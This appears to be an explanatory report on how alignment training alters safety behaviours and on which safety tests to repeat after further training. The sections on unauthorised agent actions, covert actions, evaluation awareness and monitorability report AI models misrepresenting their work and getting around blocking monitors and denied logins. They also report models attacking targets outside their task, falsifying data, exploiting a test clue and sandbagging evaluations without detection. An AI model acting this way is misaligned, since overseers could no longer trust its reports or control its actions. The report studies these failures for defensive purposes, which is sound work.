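A LoRA update can be sparse across the whole model, even though it changes nearly every weight in the matrices it is applied to. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) summarises work by Turner and colleagues, who used adapters as small as rank 1 on a single matrix. If that matrix had 4,096 rows and columns, merging the adapter would leave 99.9% of a 14-billion-weight model unchanged. Turner and colleagues found misalignment rates of up to 40% in models of that size, though not necessarily with the smallest adapter.

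Training on incorrect advice seems to cause more misalignment than training on insecure code. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found this with GPT-4o in all eight areas they tested, including health, law and car maintenance. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misalignment rates on unrelated prompts of 26.8% after narrow training on medicine, 34.5% on finance and 27.3% on sport. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial data raised the misalignment rate in Llama-3.3-70B from zero to 40.7% and lowered the model's score on an honesty benchmark from 56.3% to 46.2%.

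Only two of Schreiber and Goldstein's 12 models became misaligned in both runs, and three others did so in one run. The first two each had more than 200 billion weights, but this apparent size threshold may apply only to insecure code. Schreiber and Goldstein cite Chua and colleagues, who found no effect from insecure code in Qwen3-32B but a misalignment rate of about 42% from medical data.

The amount of training also matters, which supports part of the developer's argument. Schreiber and Goldstein saved checkpoints throughout each run of about 40 steps. In DeepSeek-V3.1, the checkpoint at step 8 showed no significant misalignment, although the model had learned at least 93% of the insecure coding task. For GPT-4o, cutting the learning rate to 3% of its usual value removed about three quarters of the misalignment and kept nearly all of the task performance. A smaller update was safer in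 these cases. But the last safe checkpoint ranged from step 8 to step 36, depending on the model and the run. The researchers found it by testing behaviour, and could not have identified it from the size of the update alone.

Reinforcement learning can also cause emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues rewarded OpenAI's o3-mini for wrong answers and found significant misalignment in many of the areas they tried, with more in a helpful-only version. Evidence on reward hacking, where a model learns to cheat to get a high score, is more mixed. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes a model that learned to cheat in some situations but didn't become misaligned more broadly. It contrasts this with an Anthropic experiment that produced strong misalignment from real coding environments but also fine-tuned the model on synthetic documents. Golechha, Black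 and Bloom (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute followed up on Anthropic's work in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* and released their checkpoints, so outsiders can compare them.

Test results also depend on which test is repeated. Wang and colleagues trained one model to cheat on real programming tasks. It scored 0% on their main misalignment test but had become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) similarly finds that a low overall rate can hide large shifts in particular behaviours, and that the rate depends on the judge, the threshold and the prompts. The percentages above therefore can't be ranked.

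Misalignment can disappear quickly as well. After Wang and colleagues trained the insecure-code GPT-4o model on secure code for 35 steps, with four examples in each step, only 0.1% of its answers were still misaligned. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives a reason for caution about such recoveries. Its models also seemed to recover almost at once, but largely because the good and bad training answers differed in length. When the lengths were equalised, further training could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again. Either way, a brief round of training can make an earlier safety result out of date.

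### What comparing checkpoints is good for

The simplest use of a weight comparison is to prove that two checkpoints are identical, so that old test results still apply unless something outside the weights has changed. A quick way to do this is to compare the files' cryptographic hashes (short codes computed from the whole file). If the hashes differ, the weights may still be the same, because the files can contain other information, and only comparing the weights directly will show whether they are.

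Comparing weights can also reveal unintended changes, including in layers that were meant to be trained. Some methods use the direction of the weight update instead of its size. One called Watch the Weights, described in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), finds the strongest directions in each layer's update and flags prompts whose activations match them unusually well. Schreiber and Goldstein cite work by Fierro and Roger, who compared weight updates with a known misalignment direction and could detect emergent misalignment during training without testing behaviour. So far, the evidence for that method comes only from models with 7 billion weights.

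Model diffing is the wider study of what changed inside a model between two versions. It often uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into a large number of features, ideally each with a meaning that people can recognise. Wang and colleagues used one with 2.1 million features to study GPT-4o:

1. They ran the model before and after fine-tuning on 44 prompts and measured how much each feature's average activation had risen.
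2. They kept the 1,000 features of most interest and added each one artificially to the original model's activations to see whether it caused misalignment.
3. They selected the ten features with the strongest effect, checked that suppressing them made misaligned models behave better, and read the texts that activated them most.

Wang and colleagues named the strongest feature "toxic persona" because it responded to quotations from morally dubious characters. Its rise separated every misaligned model they analysed from every aligned one. It also rose clearly when only 5% of the training data was bad, although the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test. This could be an early warning, since larger shares of bad data did lead to misalignment. But a threshold low enough to catch the 5% case would also flag models that pass the behavioural test, so a flag is better treated as a reason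 for more testing than as proof of a problem.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found a similar pattern in four open models. Training on misaligned data strengthened features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features related to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant. Strengthening single features in aligned models produced misalignment rates of up to 62%, so at least some of these features affect behaviour directly.

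Model diffing has no overall success rate because researchers measure success in different ways. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* illustrates this by comparing two methods. Watch the Weights counts how many hidden triggers it catches at a fixed rate of false alarms. The other method averages the difference between two models' activations at the start of ordinary text, has an AI agent describe what the fine-tuning was for, and has another model grade the description. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) tested a method on ten models with 1 to 9 billion weights, which researchers had trained to have known quirks such as treating false claims as true. The method did better than those that use sparse autoencoders and about as well as those that don't.

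Alignment training is a harder case. Wang and colleagues already knew which behaviour to look for, had prompts that produced it and studied only brief fine-tuning. When they repeated the first step using the training data instead of the test prompts, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the 100 that rose most, but the researchers don't know whether the later steps would work for an unknown problem. *Diff Mining* (2026) adds that earlier methods either need too much computation or work poorly on more complex fine-tuning. A full round of RLHF changes tone, format, refusals and helpfulness together, so a safety problem might not stand out. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that even when a feature looks important, it can be hard to tell whether fine-tuning caused it.

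Model diffing is most useful to testers for choosing which tests to repeat first. If features for deception become stronger after a training stage, for example, testers can start with deception. But finding no notable change is not a good reason to drop a test, because researchers have mostly tried these methods on behaviours they had deliberately trained into the models.

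## Which safety-relevant behaviours alignment training alters

Running the same test on the checkpoints before and after a training stage shows most clearly how that stage changes a behaviour. Researchers can do this with open pipelines such as Olmo 3 and Tulu 3. Developers of commercial models mostly publish comparisons between successive releases. Those releases also differ in pretraining and capability, so alignment training may not be what caused a change in behaviour.

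### Refusing harmful requests

Refusal training is meant to make a model turn down harmful requests while still helping with everything else. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve checkpoints of the 7B Olmo 3 model on two sets of harmful requests. Each checkpoint answered each request once, and Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether the final answer gave real help.

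| Olmo 3 7B checkpoint | Unsafe answers, SORRY-Bench | Unsafe answers, AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Reasoning version after SFT | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Reasoning version, final | 7.6% | 15.3% |
| Chat version after SFT | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Chat version, final | 3.9% | 9.8% |

SFT produced most of the reduction in unsafe answers. DPO, which is also meant to align the model, then raised the unsafe rate in both the reasoning and chat versions. On SORRY-Bench, the final reinforcement learning stage lowered the rate again, to slightly below the SFT level in the reasoning version and slightly above it in the chat version. On AILuminate, the finished chat model gave unsafe answers twice as often as its SFT checkpoint. Latif and colleagues don't establish why.

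Among models trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model, the one trained on instruction following gave unsafe answers on SORRY-Bench 10.3% of the time, the one trained on mathematics 35.1%, and the one trained on general tasks 55.7%, which is well above the base model's rate. Training for purposes other than safety can evidently raise or lower refusal rates substantially.

Refusals can change even when the weights don't. Qwen3 models have a setting that makes them reason before answering. Turning it on raised the unsafe rate from 31.7% to 40.8% in the 1.7B model and from 18.3% to 20.0% in the 8B model. A refusal result therefore applies to a specific combination of checkpoint and setting.

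Over-refusal, where a model turns down harmless requests, is the side effect to watch for. The figures above don't measure it, because a model that refused everything would score a perfect 0%. In November 2026, Anthropic published a paper on this and other gaps in safety testing. According to Business Standard, the paper points out that a model could score well by refusing every question about suicide, even though a person in distress may need sympathy and directions to human support.

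Latif and colleagues cite earlier work in which adding safety examples to SFT made Llama models safer but also made them refuse too many harmless requests. This trade-off isn't fixed, since OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra handled harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5 and was also less likely to refuse harmless ones. These sources don't measure over-refusal at each stage of a single pipeline.

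### Resisting jailbreaks

Ordinary refusal training can leave a model easy to jailbreak, because in the older chat models described earlier it mainly affected the first few tokens. OpenAI now adds adversarial training, in which a model called GPT-Red is used to provoke misbehaviour in the model being trained. This makes the trained model more resistant and is meant to preserve its ability to do legitimate work.

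OpenAI reports large gains on prompt injection, in which text from a third party, such as a web page, contains instructions meant to hijack an agent. Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks on OpenAI's internal test, up from 96.23%. The security company Gray Swan ran 1,810 attacks and estimated that the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt were independent and equally difficult, about 0.6% and 2.1% of individual attempts would succeed. Gray Swan tested a version of Astra with safeguards enabled, so the result may not reflect the weights alone.

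Astra also refused more of the fixed jailbreak prompts than earlier models did, but OpenAI had designed those prompts to defeat earlier models, so the comparison favours Astra. Astra also did better than its predecessors in OpenAI's multi-turn test, which is better evidence because the attackers adapted to Astra's replies and differed considerably from those used in training. None of these tests compares Astra before and after adversarial training, so it is unknown how much that training contributed.

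Tests that use a single message can miss jailbreaks spread over several. Business Standard reports an example from Anthropic in which a user says he wants to help a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each of his questions looks innocent, but together they amount to planning a romance scam.

### Sycophancy

A sycophantic model tells users what they want to hear. Researchers have often blamed preference training, because people tend to favour answers that agree with them. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation at every stage of three open pipelines. The study measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer after a rebuttal, how often it agreed with a user's stated opinions, and how much it flattered or validated people who asked for personal advice.

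| Model and test | Base | SFT | DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B, rebuttals | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Olmo 3 7B, opinions | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Olmo 3 7B, advice | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| Tulu 3 8B, rebuttals | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Tulu 3 8B, opinions | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Tulu 3 8B, advice | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

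Preference training never raised the sycophancy score in the third pipeline, SmolLM3. It raised the score in four of the nine comparisons overall, by an average of 4.2 points. Most of the sycophancy was already present after SFT. The largest increase after SFT, 11.7 points on opinions in Olmo 3, came from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Yang and colleagues add that much of the SFT data came from other models that had undergone preference training, so human preferences may have entered through that data.

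Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, tested the same Olmo 3 stages and got a different result. They asked 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answered correctly, then challenged the answers with 11 messages, such as a flat statement that the model was wrong. The SFT checkpoint changed its correct answer 12% of the time, and the DPO checkpoint did so 32% of the time. In Tulu 3, DPO slightly lowered the rate.

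Researchers traced the increase in sycophancy mainly to about half of Olmo 3's preference pairs, in which Qwen3-32B wrote every preferred answer and Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one. The larger model was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the smaller one on the same test. Training on those pairs alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35%, and swapping the labels reduced it to 0.6%. DPO learns from the difference between two answers, so it seems to have learned an unintended difference in sycophancy between the two Qwen models.

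Reading the data would not have given this away. Only 4% of the pairs were conversations with more than one turn, and just 11 contained a factual correction from the user, none of them followed by a sycophantic reply. Filtering out up to 60,000 suspicious examples hardly helped. (The same mechanism might explain why DPO weakened Olmo 3's refusals, but that is a guess.)

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) offers a likely explanation for why the two studies disagree about Olmo 3. Yao and colleagues tested 13 checkpoints from five model families for two behaviours. The first is shifting towards a claim that appears in the prompt, which base models already do, and do more when the claim comes from a professor. The second is giving in to a bare objection, with no argument and no rival answer. Base models usually don't give in,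 but every post-trained checkpoint did so more often than the base model it came from. Blank and colleagues mostly tested the second behaviour. Yang and colleagues used rebuttals that included justifications and citations, so they also measured how easily an argument moves the model. This explanation remains an inference because Yao and colleagues didn't test Olmo 3.

Counting how often a user's suggestion changes a model's answer can give a misleading measure of sycophancy. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.80 and a wrong one 0.10. The log-odds favour the right answer by $\ln 8$, or about 2.1, so a suggestion that shifts them by 2.5 towards the wrong answer flips the model's choice. If post-training changes the two probabilities to 0.98 and 0.01, the lead becomes 4.6, and the same suggestion no longer flips the choice. The post-trained model looks less sycophantic,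 although the suggestion shifted its log-odds by the same amount.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A late change in training can make a product more sycophantic. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update combined several candidate improvements, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much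 focus on short-term feedback.

The update's offline evaluations, including those of behaviour, generally looked good. In an A/B test, the small share of users who received the new version seemed to like it. The safety evaluations that could block a launch were mostly about malicious users, whereas sycophancy harms ordinary ones. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy.

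OpenAI had research projects on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but its launch process didn't include a sycophancy evaluation. It went ahead with the launch because the quantitative results were good, despite testers' unease, and later called that the wrong decision.

OpenAI monitored usage over the weekend and changed the system prompt late on Sunday to reduce the damage. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to add sycophancy evaluations and to let behaviour problems such as deception and hallucination block a launch, even on qualitative evidence alone. Neither account gives a sycophancy rate for the old or the new version, so the size of the change is unknown.

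### Honesty and calibration

On coding tasks chosen to elicit dishonesty, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra, for example by claiming to have run checks that it hadn't. When a search tool was unavailable, Sol failed to say so ten times as often. OpenAI attributes Astra's better alignment to changes throughout training, from the pretraining data to the grading in reinforcement learning, so these gains can't be traced to a single stage.

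A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 80% are right. Rewarding a model for answers that people like doesn't directly reward calibration. Yao and colleagues found that post-training made models hold their answers more firmly, and they cite several earlier studies in which post-trained models were overconfident. Because they measured firmness rather than calibration, their results don't show how much calibration worsened at each stage.

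### Bias and memorised private text

*More RLHF, More Trust?* (Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju, 2024) tested models aligned with general-purpose preference data for stereotypical bias, privacy, toxicity, machine ethics and truthfulness. RLHF did not reliably make the models more trustworthy, and it often made them less so.

General preference data may contain few examples relevant to bias, so any change in bias is largely a by-product of training for something else. If pretraining has made a person's phone number a likely continuation of some passage, later training is unlikely to change that unless its prompts elicit the number. A model may learn to refuse a direct request for private details and still complete the passage. Removing personal information before pretraining avoids this problem, and OpenAI says it filtered Astra's data partly for this purpose. Nobody appears to have published stage-by-stage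 measurements of bias or disclosure of memorised personal information for Olmo 3 or for a current commercial model.

### Dangerous capabilities

Refusal training stops a model from providing dangerous knowledge but may not remove that knowledge. A successful jailbreak could recover anything the training only suppressed.

In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) compared four models that are now old. They measured potentially dangerous chemistry knowledge with multiple-choice questions mild enough not to trigger refusals, then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make. GPT-4o and o1 both scored between 70% and 75% on the multiple-choice questions, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. Two models with similar knowledge scores can therefore differ widely in how often they comply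 with dangerous requests. Bowen and colleagues had no access to either model before its safety training, so they couldn't check whether that training had lowered the scores.

Other evidence suggests that alignment training suppresses knowledge rather than erasing it. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as high-risk. The model can therefore answer one user and refuse another with the same weights, which would be impossible if training had erased the knowledge. In the GPT-2 experiment described earlier, amplifying seven neurons was enough to bring toxic text back after DPO. A direct test would require running the same capability evaluation on one model before and after alignment training, with equal effort to draw out the knowledge each time. These sources don't include such a comparison, and until someone makes one, it is safer to assume that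 the capability is still there.

### Unauthorised actions by agents

An agent can do harm without anyone asking it to, by working around a restriction to finish its task. OpenAI tested for this in several ways, always without the safeguards that surround the released product.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tries to get around a second model that has blocked a command | 5% | 0% |
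| Works around a warning, such as a denied login | 64% | 19% |
| Attacks a planted target outside its assignment during a very hard hacking task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Causes an unintended outcome in office software | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Follows improper instructions on a message board meant for agents | 52% | 0% |

The first three rows show results at maximum reasoning effort. OpenAI's launch announcement gives 48% for Sol on what appears to be the third test, so the figure depends on the setting. OpenAI wrote the first two tests after Astra finished training and built no training environments to match the third, which makes it less likely that Astra just learned the right answers during training.

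In OpenAI's simulation on internal coding tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misalignment and Sol received 73. However, flags for searching for credentials were more common for Astra.

The UK AI Security Institute found a more serious exception. It gave Astra simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra sometimes attacked outside software projects, for instance by inventing identities to get malicious code accepted. This happened in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out. Astra's reasoning often included the possibility that the environment was simulated, and according to OpenAI's system card, the institute doesn't yet know how much this influenced its actions. If Astra attacked only targets it had correctly recognised as simulated, the result would be much weaker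 evidence about what it would do to real targets.

### Covert actions and evaluation awareness

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research trained o3 and o4-mini to reason about a set of rules against covert actions before acting. Covert actions include hiding or distorting information that the user would want. Across 26 tests, the rate of covert actions fell after the training from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini.

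However, the models often recognised that they were being tested. The researchers found that this awareness reduced covert actions, so part of the improvement might disappear in real use. Awareness also increased without anti-scheming training. In a separate training run focused on capabilities, the share of test runs in which the model's reasoning showed awareness of being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%.

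Test awareness seems unlikely to explain the whole drop in covert actions from 13% to 0.4% of runs. Suppose a model acts covertly in 13% of runs, then starts to recognise 20% of the tests and behaves perfectly in those. If nothing else changes, the rate falls only to about 10.4%. To reach 0.4%, the model would have to recognise nearly every test, mostly without mentioning it in its reasoning. Looking for signs of awareness in the reasoning can't rule that out.

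The problem has grown since. When Apollo tested a near-final version of Astra, the model's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at a high effort setting and 50.6% at the maximum, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the high setting. Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo concluded that, given Astra's awareness of being evaluated and only three days of testing, the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way.

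OpenAI could check the effect more directly in the simulation on internal coding tasks, where Astra showed awareness in 9.6% of tasks and Sol in 2.8%. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model showed it, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, so spoken awareness doesn't explain the improvement there. Awareness may not always make a model look safer in tests than it is. RBC-Ukraine, summarising an OpenAI article, reports that models which reasoned more about how they were being graded or monitored followed warnings more often in real work than in similar tests.

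### How readable the model's reasoning is to monitors

Developers use other models to check a reasoning model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering) for signs of misbehaviour. Alignment training isn't normally meant to change how readable this reasoning is, but it could do so by accident. If training penalises a model for bad thoughts, the model may learn to hide them.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra on 3 September, states that Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitors that saw only the chain of thought found it harder to work out what Astra had done, mostly because it wrote less and sometimes almost nothing. Astra can also control its reasoning much better than Sol. OpenAI asked models to follow rules in their chain of thought, such as using only lowercase letters. In chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time,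 compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5.

OpenAI says that Astra's control over its reasoning rose especially during reinforcement learning, unlike in previous models, and that the rise goes along with a growing ability to solve problems without written reasoning. It is fairly confident that grading the chain of thought put no significant direct pressure on the model, and quite confident that architecture changes weren't responsible, but it is still investigating. OpenAI does not name alignment training as a cause. However, it doesn't separate the parts of reinforcement learning that taught values from those that taught skills, so alignment training could have contributed indirectly.

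The remark about architecture matters because Astra is reportedly a looped transformer, a design that passes text through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation without producing written reasoning. The experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) were less worried about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all.

Monitoring actions as well as reasoning helps considerably. When OpenAI told Astra to secretly sabotage its systems, Astra almost never got past a sensitive monitor that was built for the test and could see everything Astra did. Deliberate failure is harder to catch because it can look just like an honest mistake. When told to underperform on evaluations, Astra could do so without being noticed, even by monitors built to detect it.

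## Choosing which tests to repeat, and on which version of the model

After another round of training, a developer has a set of safety results for the old checkpoint and few or none for the release candidate, the checkpoint it plans to release. Four questions, asked about each old result in order, settle most cases:

1. Will users get exactly the weights that the testers used?
2. Did the test measure what the model does by default, or the best it can do?
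3. Does the test depend on the model's internal activations?
4. How close was the result to a threshold at which the developer would act differently?

The developer uses the answers to sort the tests into three groups. It repeats the first group on every release candidate. It repeats the second unless a bridging test, which is a small comparison of the two checkpoints, shows no change. For the third, it keeps the existing results.

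### Working through the questions

If the weights are identical, results that depend only on the weights still hold, but results that also depend on the rest of the product may not. For example, turning on reasoning in the smallest Qwen3 model described earlier raised its rate of unsafe answers by nine points without changing any weights. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* describes two configurations of one model. Fable 5, for general use, has extra safeguards that block work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5 lifts the relevant ones for a small number of trusted partners. If both run the same weights, one capability study can cover both, but a jailbreak test of Fable 5 can't cover Mythos 5 because Mythos 5 lacks some of the safeguards being tested.

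Tests of default behaviour need repeating if the weights have changed. The Olmo 3 chat model gave unsafe answers on one test twice as often at the end of post-training as it had after SFT, and the GPT-4o update made the model sycophantic although each part of the update had looked beneficial alone. The size of a weight update doesn't reliably predict changes like these. Safeguard tests also need repeating, because a refusal is a default behaviour that attackers try to defeat.

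The third question concerns probes and activation classifiers, which are small models trained to recognise features such as harmful content from the main model's activations. OpenAI uses them to pause Astra's output while a separate check decides whether the content is harmful. It trains and tunes them separately for each model because activation patterns differ between models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI's internal monitoring applies such classifiers to every token a model generates.

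A classifier can fail after alignment training even if the model still separates harmful from harmless text. Suppose the classifier gives harmful text an average score of 3 and harmless text 1, and raises an alarm above 2. If DPO shifts the model's activations so that every score falls by 1.2, harmful text averages 1.8 and mostly passes without an alarm. Lowering the alarm level to 0.8 would fix this, but the developer will find the problem only by running labelled examples through the new checkpoint.

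For capability results, the distance to the threshold matters most. Astra scored 0.528 on a test of predicting which variants of a virus shell will package successfully, where OpenAI's provisional threshold is 0.600. On a test of predicting which coronaviruses enter which animals' cells, it scored 0.42 against a threshold of 0.75. A modest improvement in biology could move Astra past the first threshold but is very unlikely to move it past the second.

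A threshold matters only if crossing it would change what the developer does. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 explains that whether a model has crossed the threshold matters less when the necessary protections are already in place. Anthropic treats Opus 5 as able to help people with basic technical training make known biological or chemical weapons, though it does not claim to be sure of this. A developer that takes this position can put less effort into proving the capability again and more into checking the protections.

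### What to do with each type of test

| Test | Version to test | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals and over-refusals | Release candidate, without product filters | Repeat |
| Jailbreaks and prompt injection | Release candidate, with and without filters | Repeat old attacks and look for new ones |
| Sycophancy, deception, unauthorised actions | Release candidate, with the product's system prompt and tools | Repeat |
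| Probes and activation classifiers | Release candidate | Check on labelled examples, retrain if needed, then repeat |
| Automated capability questions | Helpful-only version and release candidate | Repeat, because they are cheap |
| Long expert studies of capability | Helpful-only version | Bridge, or repeat if near a threshold |
| Human studies, such as laboratory trials | Helpful-only version | Bridge, or repeat if near a threshold |
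| Any test, if weights and settings are identical | None | Keep the old result |

Propensity and safeguard tests go in the group to repeat every time because later training can easily change their results and most of them can run automatically. They need to include harmless requests, because testing only harmful ones would miss an increase in unnecessary refusals. Astra handled severe biology requests safely 99.8% of the time, up from 94.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the share of harmless biology requests it handled without refusing too much fell from 98.9% to 97.8%. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, found a larger shift when it tested the two models with their safeguards. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused, up from 66.2%, and allowed 95.3% of harmless ones, down from 99%.

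Expert red-teaming is the hardest case in this group because it is expensive and automated replays of old attacks cover only part of it. OpenAI found no material regressions when it replayed earlier jailbreaks against Astra, but when it searched for new techniques, it found more jailbreaks that elicited help with writing exploits, which it then worked to block. Even automated searches for new attacks can take a lot of compute, and one measured portion of OpenAI's took an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours. A reasonable compromise is to replay every old attack on each candidate, add a short new search, and save full expert red-teaming for larger changes.

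Expensive capability studies go in the bridging group because a short round of alignment training is unlikely to teach a model virology. The old results still need some check before they are carried over, since the same release may include reinforcement learning on code or science, which can add skill. If the new training targeted the skill that the study measured, or the old result was close to the threshold, the developer should skip the bridging test and repeat the study.

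Results from identical weights can be reused, except for old capability results. Testers may have found better prompts or tools since then, and an old score shows only what they could get the model to do at the time.

Anthropic may also skip expensive human trials for a model that doesn't advance the capability frontier, because the results are unlikely to change its risk assessment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes that the model doesn't advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model. If a stronger model has already passed a test of dangerous capability, a weaker one should pass too. But this reasoning doesn't extend to behaviour. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 also found no advance in the frontier. It rated the model's alignment risk as very low, but higher than that of previous Sonnet models.

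### How to run a bridging test

A bridging test uses a quick measurement to decide whether a slow one still applies. The steps are simple:

1. Choose a quick test of the skill that the costly study measured.
2. Decide in advance how large a change would trigger a full repeat.
3. Run the test on both checkpoints, with the same prompts, tools, time limits and graders.
4. Read a sample of the transcripts.
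5. If the change is within the limit, keep the old study and record which checkpoint it came from. Otherwise, repeat the study.

The old checkpoint has to be retested because its published score may no longer be comparable. OpenAI warns that policies, graders and datasets change between system cards. It also replaced the public grader for a hacking benchmark after finding that the grader could not reliably identify which flaw a model had exploited. A difference between scores from before and after such a change could come from the test as well as the model.

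Reading transcripts helps to catch scores that don't reflect the ability being tested. In one of OpenAI's protein tests, models had to pick out the proteins that bind to a target, without being told how many there were. Some interim checkpoints inferred that there was exactly one from a variable name in the test environment that contained "single_true". If only the newer of two checkpoints uses a clue like this, the bridging test will show an improvement that comes from the clue rather than from greater skill in biology.

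The method in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* system card would suit a bridging test of everyday behaviour. OpenAI took users' anonymised conversations with GPT-5.4, had GPT-5.5 write a new final reply to each, and labelled the results automatically. Because both models answer the same conversations, differences between users don't affect the comparison. However, the older model wrote the earlier replies, so the test won't show how the conversations would have developed with the new model.

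Quick tests can also miss what a more expensive study would find. On automated chemistry and biology tests, Opus 5 performed about as well as Mythos 5 and sometimes slightly better, but Anthropic concluded from additional evidence that Mythos 5 was stronger in this area. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes a partial remedy. The company built automated evaluations to keep up with more frequent model updates, and it continues to run expert-led studies to make sure the automated tests measure the right things.

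The limit in a bridging test should also be cautious. It has to be wider than the random variation between two runs of one checkpoint, but much narrower than the distance to the threshold. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, applies the same logic in its *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a sample policy for developers whose models are not yet at the frontier. Under the policy, results on simple benchmarks determine whether a fuller set of safety measures comes into force. The thresholds are deliberately low because the benchmarks are only rough proxies for dangerous capabilities.

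Developers should always compare a new release with the checkpoint that had the full study. Suppose the limit is a 3-point increase and each of five releases scores 2 points higher than the one before. Every release passes if the developer compares it only with its predecessor, but the fifth is 10 points above the studied checkpoint.

### Why capability tests need a helpful-only model

A model gets no credit for a question it refuses, even if it knows the answer, so refusal training can make it look less capable than it is. One of OpenAI's biology tests has 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge and a threshold of 80%. Astra scored 63.33%, but when OpenAI counted refusals and partial answers as correct, the score rose to 90%, above the threshold. OpenAI attributes most of the very large jumps in some of its reported scores to safety training rather than to changes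 in capability.

OpenAI's way of adjusting for refusals gives an upper limit on the score, because the model would probably have got some of the 16 refused questions wrong. SecureBio instead leaves refused questions out, which here would give 38 correct out of 44, or about 86%. That is a fair estimate if the refused questions are as hard as the others. Both methods put Astra above the threshold, but on another test only one of them might put a model above it.

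A helpful-only model avoids most of this guesswork because it answers the questions. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, explain that developers often have to make such a version specially. They may train a model for helpfulness and refusals at the same time, so no earlier checkpoint has all the skills and none of the refusals.

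The release candidate should take the capability tests as well, because a specially made helpful-only version isn't always the more capable of the two. OpenAI ran both versions of Astra on its new biology tests:

| Test | Released model | Helpful-only model | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of mutations on a human protein | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Entry of coronaviruses into cells | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
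| Evolution of a virus that infects bacteria (lower is better) | 13.13 | 12.58 | 9.40 |

The helpful-only model did better on two tests and worse on one. The gaps are small and may be due to chance. On the protein test, OpenAI reported the better of the two scores, which is the cautious choice when measuring the most a model can do.

A helpful-only label also needs checking. Bowen and colleagues point out that Meta described some models as running "without guardrails" although they still refused requests, and that Anthropic called older Claude models "low-refusal" without defining the term. Anthropic did check for Claude Opus 4.6. According to a passage that the blogger thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, it drew 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests of two partly trained snapshots, as well as the final snapshot and a helpful-only one, and had another Claude model look for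 refusals, deliberate mistakes and unhelpful answers.

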